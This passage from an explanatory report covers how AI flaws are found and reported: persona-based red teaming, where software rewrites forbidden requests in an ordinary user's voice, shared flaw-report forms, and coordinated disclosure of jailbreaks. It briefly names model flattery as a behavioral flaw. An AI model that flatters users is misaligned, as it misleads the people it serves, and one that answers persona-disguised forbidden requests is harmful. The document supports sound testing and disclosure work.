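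Privacy is the main obstacle for everyone else. OpenAI removed identifying details from the ChatGPT conversations and published only totals, so outsiders can't repeat the study. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. It is useful to outside researchers but a poor substitute for recent data. Forecasts made from it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time.

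### Testers in ordinary roles

When real conversations aren't available, testers can imitate ordinary users. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team recommends testing for harmful content that benign users get by accident as well as content that people get by trying to bypass safeguards. It considers the accidental case "probably worse" even when the content is the same, presumably because the user never wanted it. NIST's ARIA pilot had different people play the ordinary user and the attacker.

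Software can play the roles too. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes a program that rewrites a prompt as a particular character might phrase it, such as an expert red teamer or an ordinary user like a yoga instructor. The rewriting changes the speaker more than the request, so if all the original prompts come from a list of forbidden requests, the yoga instructor will still be asking for something forbidden.

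A later study with the same name, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), suggests that companies take characters from their existing customer research, which would save time when a release is near. It also warns that playing a character may protect testers' wellbeing but lead them away from what real users experience. This warning is worth taking seriously because simulated patients did much better than real people in the British medical trial.

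Talking to users would make the roles more realistic, but red teamers often have no direct contact with them, according to *Organization Matters* (2025). The study also cautions that user research would add to the already heavy cognitive and emotional burden of the work.

### Shared channels for reporting flaws

Someone outside a company who finds a failure must first work out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

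Five of the 12 reporting systems accept only security vulnerabilities or security incidents, so someone who finds a jailbreak has more places to report it than someone who gets bad medical advice from a model. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allow anonymous reports. Developers want to know the version of the model and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

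Longpre and colleagues built a shared form for reporting flaws, with only six required fields. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the later questions depend on the answers. The reporter can send the completed form to several developers, databases and security organisations at once. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, and the team fixed unclear terms and added missing options. No one yet knows whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

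Sending one report to several companies matters because the same flaw can affect competing models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors or make them public. Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to keep reports private, since a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to attackers.

Conventional software security has dealt with this problem for about 30 years through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company and allows time for a fix before telling the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar system for AI and noted that the procedure also protects finders by showing their good faith.

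Giving developers advance warning works best when everyone agrees that something is wrong and a specific repair exists. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore separates security vulnerabilities from "behavioral flaws" in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Developers get advance warning of the vulnerabilities, which include the most serious jailbreaks. Most problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioral flaws. Flattery probably does too, because people disagree about how much is too much and no single repair would remove it.

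The law can also discourage people from reporting. Possessing sexual images of children may be illegal even as evidence of what a model produced, and few of the 12 systems explain what to do with such images. The form from Longpre and colleagues doesn't accept them and directs these cases to the appropriate authorities. Researchers who use AI models to look for security flaws also face legal uncertainty. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none would legally protect them.
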